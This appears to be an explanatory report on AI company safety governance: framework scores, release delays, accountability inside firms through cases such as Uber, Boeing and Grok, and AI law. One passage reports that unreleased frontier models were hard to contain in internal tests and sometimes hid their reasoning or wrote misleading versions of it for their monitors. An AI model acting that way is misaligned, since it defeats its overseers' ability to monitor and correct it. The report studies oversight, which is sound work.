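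Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Some of the shortfall is natural in such a young industry, but not all of it, since a company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pause commitment and introduced Risk Reports.

The gap between best and typical practice was widest in governance, where a company combining the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most frameworks did not commit the company to having an executive in charge of risk, so the median score on that criterion was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks give little sign of commitment from the top, though a company may have a powerful head of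 safety whom its framework doesn't mention.

Many of the promises were too vague to test. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

The scores measured whether companies had made a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was or what the companies did. If one company promised ten checks and carried out four, while another promised three and carried out six, the first would get the better score even though the second delivered more safety effort.

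Documents are an even poorer guide to risk culture and to whether staff feel able to speak up. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy, and in March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets employees make informal inquiries. This makes it easier to raise a concern. But outsiders cannot judge whether the channel works without knowing how many people used it and what happened to them and their complaints.

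The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers other safety practices as well as frameworks, using 33 indicators in six domains. That should make it a closer measure of delivered effort, but with fewer questions, it covers each company's framework in less detail. Outside graders also have to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that does good safety work without publishing it may get a worse grade than one that publishes a lot.

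Estimates of safety headcount seem more concrete, but they depend on who counts as safety staff. Olson suggested in March 2026 that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. In a hypothetical company of 3,000 people, 60 researchers study how to keep models under control, 90 people protect the weights, and 150 deal with misuse by customers. Safety staff make up 2% of the company if only the researchers count, 5% if the security staff count too, and 10% if all three groups do.

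Reorganisations distort these counts too. When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, the team's headcount fell from about 25 to zero, but some of those people may have continued the same research elsewhere in the company. Headcounts also don't show whether safety researchers have the chips they need for their work.

### Delayed models

A company can also show that it takes safety seriously by accepting a less capable product or a later release. For example, it might leave material about cyberattacks out of a new model's training, even if this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

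The company would have given up a measurable amount of capability, and the change would have reached the product. But if its previous model scored only 30%, users would still get a model far better at hacking than the last one. The measure would reduce the danger the new model added but come nowhere near eliminating it.

OpenAI has accepted delays when there was clear evidence of a problem. Fortune reported in August 2026 that, by OpenAI's account, the company had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In October, OpenAI decided to shelve the Astra launch. It was good that OpenAI stopped, but these cases don't show how it would respond to weaker evidence.

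By late November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought much longer delays were necessary. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard or impossible to contain, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

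Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

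Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, so "many employees" could mean a majority or a small, well-informed minority. An anonymous survey of everyone who had worked with the unreleased models would be more informative. The doubts also don't show that either company broke a promise. A company that withholds a model because its staff think it is unsafe is delivering safety effort to the public, but withholding the model does much less to reduce the risks from using it inside the company.

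Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave details of the delay. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

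A delay makes a model safer only if people use the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment. If 100 people do safety work for six weeks, that adds up to more than 11 years of one person's work. The reassignment is better evidence of safety effort than the delay itself, though we don't know how long the staff will stay or how much they will get done while learning a new field.

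How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But outsiders can't check whether the training would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it had an unusually large audience for a display of caution.

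Amodei made one new promise specific enough to test. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company calls the policy experimental. To check it, an outsider would need to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model for such research.

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed training its latest frontier model by six weeks, so a company can deliver costly safety work that no rule requires. But the people who choose to do such work can also choose when to stop it. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He did not say what progress would satisfy him,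 so if training starts in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

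## Who is held responsible inside a company when safety fails?

When safety work falls short, "the person responsible" can mean whoever had the task, whoever had the authority to decide, whoever has to explain what happened, or whoever bears the penalty. In a large company these can be four different people, whereas in a one-person workshop they are all the owner.

At the imaginary AI company described earlier, which checks each new model's reasoning for signs of cheating, an engineer has the task of running the monitor. The head of product has the authority to launch a model while the monitor is broken. If that model then cheats customers, the head of safety has to explain it to the board, and the company dismisses the engineer. The head of product, who decided to launch it, keeps the credit for launching on time.

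Companies have to divide responsibility for safety to some extent, since executives can't test every model themselves and engineers can't weigh one launch against everything else the company is doing. But people have less reason to refuse a risk if they won't bear the consequences, and an employee who is given a safety task without the authority to carry it out may see a problem and be unable to fix it.

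### The problem of many hands

Many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions, so it is often hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands (Thompson, 1980). He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing what was going wrong, and blaming everyone makes a careful engineer as guilty as a reckless manager.

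In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) asks of each individual whether something they did or failed to do helped cause the harm, and whether they could have done otherwise, rather than acting in ignorance or under compulsion.

Thompson thinks most of the standard excuses people in organisations make are weaker than they sound. One is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Suppose two managers each sign a waiver that lets a launch go ahead, and either signature would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that their own made no difference, and if we accept the excuse from both, nobody caused the launch. Thompson counts both managers as causes, because each signature would have been necessary if the other had been missing.

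Ignorance of a particular mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have expected mistakes of that kind, even if nobody could have predicted that one. For example, an executive who rewards crews for finishing quickly should expect some of them to skip precautions. Someone who says "I had no choice" usually had choices but disliked them all, so we have to ask which ones were realistic.

The harm may still be far greater than what we can fairly blame on individuals. Thompson therefore proposes naming people in advance whose job is to look for faults in how the organisation works, and to change them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, we know whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is hard to combine because much of that knowledge comes from friends on the inside. An overseer who can only recommend changes also lacks the authority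 to make them, and may be blamed for faults that executives declined to fix.

Accident investigators often avoid blaming individuals to concentrate on the conditions behind an error. Thompson thinks this can go too far. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson argues that investigators still need to identify individual errors, because otherwise they can't distinguish them from faults in the organisation.

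### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had only limited control over it. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

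This differs from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to pick a victim. Elish shows how the rules in aviation can put the blame on the crew. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over control this way in an emergency and the crew can't cope, the crew is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

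Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. That is plausible, but a few selected cases can't show how often it happens.

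Kroll and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They argue that many current safety methods rely on front-line developers and users to notice problems, "laundering responsibility" for safety to them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

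The software did fail. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

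Vasquez did not take over in time because she was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards it. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez therefore had more control than Elish's term suggests.

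But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do very badly, which was to watch for rare failures in a machine that nearly always works. She had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers.

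Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also its safety manager, so the same person had to keep the test programme running and judge whether it was too dangerous to run.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of precautions against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

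In the criminal case, only Vasquez was punished. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in the letter (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone.

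Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). But the managers who had removed the second driver never faced charges.

Prosecuting Vasquez was defensible, since she broke a rule that she could have followed. Judged by Thompson's two questions, the managers would also be responsible. A second driver might well have prevented the crash, and Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had reason to expect that another would. Holding them responsible is a moral judgement, whereas a prosecutor would have had to prove a crime. But when Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made three changes that Vasquez had no authority to make: it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that raised an alert when a driver looked away.

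### Boeing and its chief technical pilot

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors got money from the company but failed to convict the only employee they charged, Mark Forkner, who had been the aircraft's chief technical pilot. His job was to work out with the regulator, the FAA, what pilot manuals and training should cover. He had no authority over the design of MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, or over Boeing's goal of sparing airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each plane if its pilots needed that training.

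In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay just over $2.5bn, made up of $1.77bn for airlines, $500m for the families of the dead and a fine of $243.6m, less than 10% of the total. According to the settlement, senior management had not facilitated the deception.

A grand jury indicted Forkner that October. The most damaging evidence was a 2016 message, written after a simulator session, telling a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors argued that he then hid what he had learned. His lawyers said that the simulator had been faulty, that Boeing's engineers had never told him they had made MCAS more powerful, and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four fraud charges after less than two hours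 of deliberation.

Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal don't strictly contradict each other, because companies settle for many reasons and a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. But no court has convicted anyone of the deception that Boeing paid for. If Forkner's account is true, he contributed to the danger by telling the FAA something he didn't know was wrong. We should then ask who was supposed to make sure that the pilot speaking for Boeing knew what its engineers had changed. Thompson wants somebody to look for this kind of fault in advance.

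Boeing's executives had far more authority than Forkner. The company replaced the head of its airliner business in October 2019 and dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, two months later. Muilenburg got no severance pay but left with about $62m in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1m, less than 2% of that sum, to settle a financial regulator's charge that after the crashes he had misled investors about the plane's safety. Losing such a job is a real penalty, but Forkner could have gone to prison for decades. Nobody stood trial over GM's ignition switch, though GM dismissed 15 employees.

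### Grok's unauthorised changes

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that its instructions included ignoring sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process.

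Both explanations blame an individual, but they also show a weakness in the company. If they are accurate, one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval, and this was still possible three months after xAI had seen it happen. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, gives several reasons why risk management can look good on paper but not work, including a failure to anticipate people who deliberately get round a safeguard. A review that staff can skip is an example. By May, whoever had the authority to stop staff skipping the review had less excuse than the employee who skipped it.

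xAI then promised to stop employees changing the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to have a team monitor Grok around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed a software update of its own, which had been live for 16 hours, and did not say that anyone had acted without permission. Requiring approval for every change would not have prevented that, unless the person approving it had also tested what the update did.

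Outsiders cannot easily tell who was supposed to review changes to Grok, who could waive the review, or whether anyone was penalized. xAI's published safety framework is little help. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model and zero for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. But such frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, so xAI may have had controls on Grok's instructions that its framework left out.

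### Who can stop a release

The other leading companies' frameworks give more detail about who decides, though some are clearer than others. The table draws on Stelling and colleagues' assessment. Anthropic's column describes the policy that version 3.0 replaced in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff, who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Staff, who write similar reports | Staff; reporting lines unclear |
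| Who advises | A standing Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams and outside experts; no standing committee | Not specified |
| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies that the framework does not name |
| Who can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Not specified | Not specified |
| What the board sees | Whatever reports its committee requires | The reports on capabilities and safeguards | Not specified |

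OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on safety but lacks authority over the final decisions. Under the company's framework, leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a group but only 50% for the group's power to challenge management. The staff who run the tests have even less authority, since they can only report to the group.

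This arrangement is reasonable if executives are held responsible for their decisions. They have to consider the whole company, and product managers might leave safety entirely to a team that could veto every launch. But if executives overrule the group and something goes wrong, outsiders need to be able to learn that the group was overruled. The written justification that OpenAI's 2026 governance framework calls for could show who made the decision and what they knew, if someone independent can read it.

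Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer more authority. The officer and the chief executive both had to approve relevant training and release decisions, and the officer also had to ensure that safety work got enough resources. An officer with those powers can refuse approval or provide more resources when a team is short of time. However, the officer also received staff reports that the company was breaking its policy, and might have approved the decision being reported. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

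Anthropic also shared release decisions with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before going ahead. Being told about a decision is much weaker than being able to reverse it, but it makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody could have objected. Google DeepMind's framework isn't detailed enough for outsiders to tell who could have objected, though its parent company, Google, may have clear internal rules that it has not published.

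### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies assign responsibility for risk through a scheme called the three lines of defence. The first line is the operating teams, which build and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who help the operating teams and challenge how they manage those risks. The third is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board instead of to management. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisations followed it.

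Uber's self-driving division made its head of operations the safety manager as well, which in effect merged the operating teams with the risk staff. This arrangement leaves nobody to disagree, because the same person takes the risks and checks them.

Schuett adapts the scheme to AI companies. The manager of each product or research project would be responsible for its risks. Preferably, a single executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, would have overall responsibility, since dividing it between two executives would dilute it. A chief risk officer would lead the risk staff. Auditors might hire outsiders to attack a model and see whether the company had missed any dangers, or they might look for ways that researchers could get around a policy.

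Schuett would generally not give the risk staff's role to a company's existing safety and ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Under this scheme, a company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody whose job is to challenge its managers.

The scheme deliberately doesn't give risk staff the final say, so that the people who create a risk can't pass responsibility for it to someone else. Critics of its record in banking point out that operating managers earn more by taking risks. Risk staff may be too close to those managers, know too little to argue with them, or see only what the operating teams choose to show. Auditors may arrive too late or side with management. Putting several people in charge of a risk may also leave nobody really in charge, so the scheme can worsen the problem of many hands that it was meant to solve.

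Internal auditing is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In one survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of business units that auditors had visited perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But the survey measured perceptions rather than accidents, and companies may send auditors to their riskiest units, which have the most room to improve anyway.

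Schuett suggests that good evidence is scarce partly because randomised trials of organisational changes aren't feasible, but this seems too pessimistic. California's regulator randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, and a company with 40 business units could draw lots to decide which 20 its auditors visit first.

Most AI companies' frameworks contain little or nothing about internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 0% for it, but 90% for oversight by a board committee. OpenAI's directors can therefore reverse a release, but may have to rely on the executives who approved it for information. Schuett thinks part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company for this reason.

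Outside auditors can do some of this work, though they visit less often, and companies may not want to show them sensitive research. Their reviews can also be narrow. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a safety report without having to judge whether the report was correct.

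## Does making individuals answerable make firms safer?

When a regulator fines a company, the money comes from its shareholders, and the managers who could have prevented the failure may lose very little. Suppose a safety check would cost a company $1m and lower the chance of a $500m fine by one percentage point. The company would gain $4m on average, so it should do the check. But suppose the check would also delay a launch and cost the executive in charge a $200,000 bonus. If the executive owns 0.1% of the company, their share of the gain is only $4,000, so they have a strong reason to skip the check.

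A personal penalty could change this, but it would have to be very large if it depended on a rare accident. The executive is still $196,000 worse off for doing the check. If the check made the penalty one percentage point less likely, the penalty would have to be about $20m to outweigh that loss. If a regulator instead had a 10% chance of discovering the missing check, whether or not anything had gone wrong, a penalty of about $2m would be enough. A named executive would then have a reason to make sure that staff had done the work.

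The main argument against personal penalties is that they keep firms from learning about problems. Staff who expect punishment for a mistake will hide it, and many keep quiet even without a threat. An executive who must answer for every danger they know about may prefer not to find out. Blame can also end an investigation too early. If a company dismisses an engineer for loading the wrong file but leaves two files with almost identical names, the next engineer can make the same mistake.

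These arguments mostly concern different people. Executives have the money and authority to prevent failures, while front-line staff usually see the errors first. A company could therefore punish executives who neglect their duties and spare staff who make honest mistakes. But executives who fear punishment may retaliate against anyone who reports a problem in their area.

### Just culture

One attempt to reconcile these aims, which safety specialists call "just culture", is to excuse honest error and punish recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a version for hospitals in 2001. Under it, managers should console someone who makes a slip, such as picking up the wrong one of two similar vials. They should coach someone who no longer notices the danger of a shortcut they take, and punish only someone who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. The outcome isn't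 supposed to matter, so a reckless nurse who harms nobody deserves punishment more than a careful nurse whose slip kills a patient.

James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person who did it will do little to prevent a repeat. The test's result can be hard to interpret. The 18 drivers whom Uber had caught breaking its phone rules may all have been reckless, or the rule may have been unrealistic.

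Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objects that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. Usually a manager draws it after the event, when the danger looks obvious. That manager may also have created the time pressure that made the shortcut attractive.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

American aviation has a more definite bargain. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

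The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes the names and sends the reporter a receipt. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it still records the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension as long as the reporter

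- sent the report within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not lack the necessary competence;
- had no other violation in the previous five years.

Pilots and others have since sent in well over a million reports. We don't know how many accidents these reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. We also can't use them to measure how common a problem is, because sending one is voluntary.

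Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially without being punished. Its air traffic control service says reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to 40–50 in the first year after the change. The number of actual events is unlikely to have tripled so quickly, so the threat of punishment had probably kept controllers from reporting most of them. We can't tell from these figures whether such events became less common afterwards.

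### Britain's senior bankers

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers could escape responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, addresses both excuses. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, which the bank gives to the regulators along with a map of who is in charge of what. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators have to prove that the manager failed to take those steps, because the government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had.

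A computer failure at the bank TSB shows how the regime can work. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new system, and many customers then could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620, because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. The bank's fine was about 600 times as large as his. Personal accountability is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but it did not do so here, although the regime had been in force for two years when TSB moved the records.

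The regulators' own evaluations of the regime are favourable. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the survey measured opinions, and firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The Financial Conduct Authority found in 2019 that senior managers took the regime seriously, but many firms could not explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. In 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, which suggests that much of what it produced was paperwork.

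### The president of a supermarket chain

American courts can convict an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him about rodents in an Acme warehouse in Philadelphia. They found more in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park argued that he had left the matter to dependable subordinates, but the jury convicted him and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

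Under this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. Park could not defend himself by saying he had delegated the work, because he had already been warned by the trouble in Philadelphia that his system was not working.

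Park was fined $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business, were each sentenced to three months in prison after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Such prosecutions are rare, and there seems to be no good study of whether they make food safer. The doctrine applies only under certain laws, mainly those on food, drugs and pollution.

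### Directors who never asked about safety

Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important legal and business risks to their attention. They can be liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. But they are not liable just because a system they set up in good faith missed something, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

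*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks that are central to a company's business. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and had no rule requiring managers to tell it about bad test results. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

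In 2021 another Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to proceed. The judge found it plausible that the board had no regular way of monitoring aircraft safety before the crashes, and that it treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5m without admitting fault. Their insurers paid this to Boeing, so the directors' own losses were mostly reputational.

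Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for staff who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Its board had created a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The incident shows that basic factory work can go undone even when a board has the right structure, though one incident can't show that the committee was useless.

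### Corporate manslaughter in Britain

Before 2008, a British company could be convicted of manslaughter only if prosecutors proved that an individual senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty. This was easier to prove in small firms, where the owner often ran the job that killed someone. Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries after one of its ferries capsized and killed 193 people, but the case failed in 1990.

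The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets courts convict an organisation if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death. But senior management's failings must be a substantial part of that failure. The old difficulty of convicting large companies therefore partly remains, because their senior managers may be many levels away from the people who skipped a precaution.

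The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had eight employees. The government had expected 10–13 prosecutions a year, but courts convicted only about 25 organisations in the Act's first ten years, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. Large firms more often face charges under ordinary health and safety law, which can also bring heavy fines.

The Act doesn't make individuals answerable, but prosecutors can charge a manager separately with manslaughter, or with a safety offence that the manager allowed through neglect. Deaths at work fell in Britain around the time the Act took effect, but they had been falling for decades and a recession had just cut construction work, so the Act deserves little credit.

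### Better conduct or fewer accidents?

Nearly all the evidence on these four designs concerns conduct or paperwork. It shows that managers know their responsibilities and that boards have set up committees. These changes could well reduce accidents, but nobody has shown convincingly that they do. Records of "reasonable steps" don't show which managers are careful, because managers who only want a defence will keep them too.

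A Chinese programme provides more direct evidence on deaths, though for government officials instead of company executives. In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for different kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that far fewer provinces reported totals just above a ceiling than just below it. Real accident totals would not cluster this way, so officials were probably manipulating the figures. Reported deaths also fell more in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives. Part of that fall may be real, but the manipulation makes it hard to know how much.

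The evidence for punishing companies is also modest. In 2016, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled studies of corporate crime and found no clear deterrent effect from laws alone, though combinations of measures worked better. The evidence for protecting people who report problems is stronger. Johnson, Schwab and Koval linked protection from retaliatory firing to fewer workplace deaths. AI law has so far done more to protect people who report problems than to make executives answerable.

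### Who must answer under AI law?

The table draws on three sets of AI rules that deal with responsibility inside companies: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU code's safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
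|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties |
| Internal responsibility | Company describes its own governance practices | Same | Company assigns set duties to its board and executives |
| Individuals named to the government | None | Three contacts, who receive inquiries | None required by the chapter |
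| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | No provision | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of healthy culture |
| Who pays a penalty | The company | The company | The company, under the EU's AI Act |

None of the three names an individual who must answer personally if safety work goes undone. New York comes closest in form, because a large developer must file the names of its contacts with the state (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). But these contacts only have to receive questions, so a junior lawyer could do the job. The law also leaves a company free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

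The EU code goes furthest in substance. A company can satisfy the code's main measure on responsibility by making a board committee responsible for oversight and having executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates. It must also put another executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, in charge of monitoring those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, must assure the board that the system is adequate. The board must also check whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

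This resembles the British bankers' map of responsibilities, but without the personal penalty. Companies can choose another way to comply with the AI Act, but the underlying duties are binding. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so there has been little time to see any effect.

California's law lets companies choose their own governance practices. Gallagher compares its maximum fine with OpenAI's value of $730bn. Proportionally, it is like fining someone who has $100,000 about 14 cents. Such a fine would barely affect shareholders and might not affect executives at all.

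California's protection for whistleblowers is more substantial. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against covered employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law's safety rules. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can sue, so they don't have to wait for the state to act.

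But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers a danger might not qualify. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers reports of illegal conduct, so it may not help someone worried about a danger that is legal.

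The new protection covers reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It would therefore do little for someone like Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed, by his account, over how he communicated with METR.

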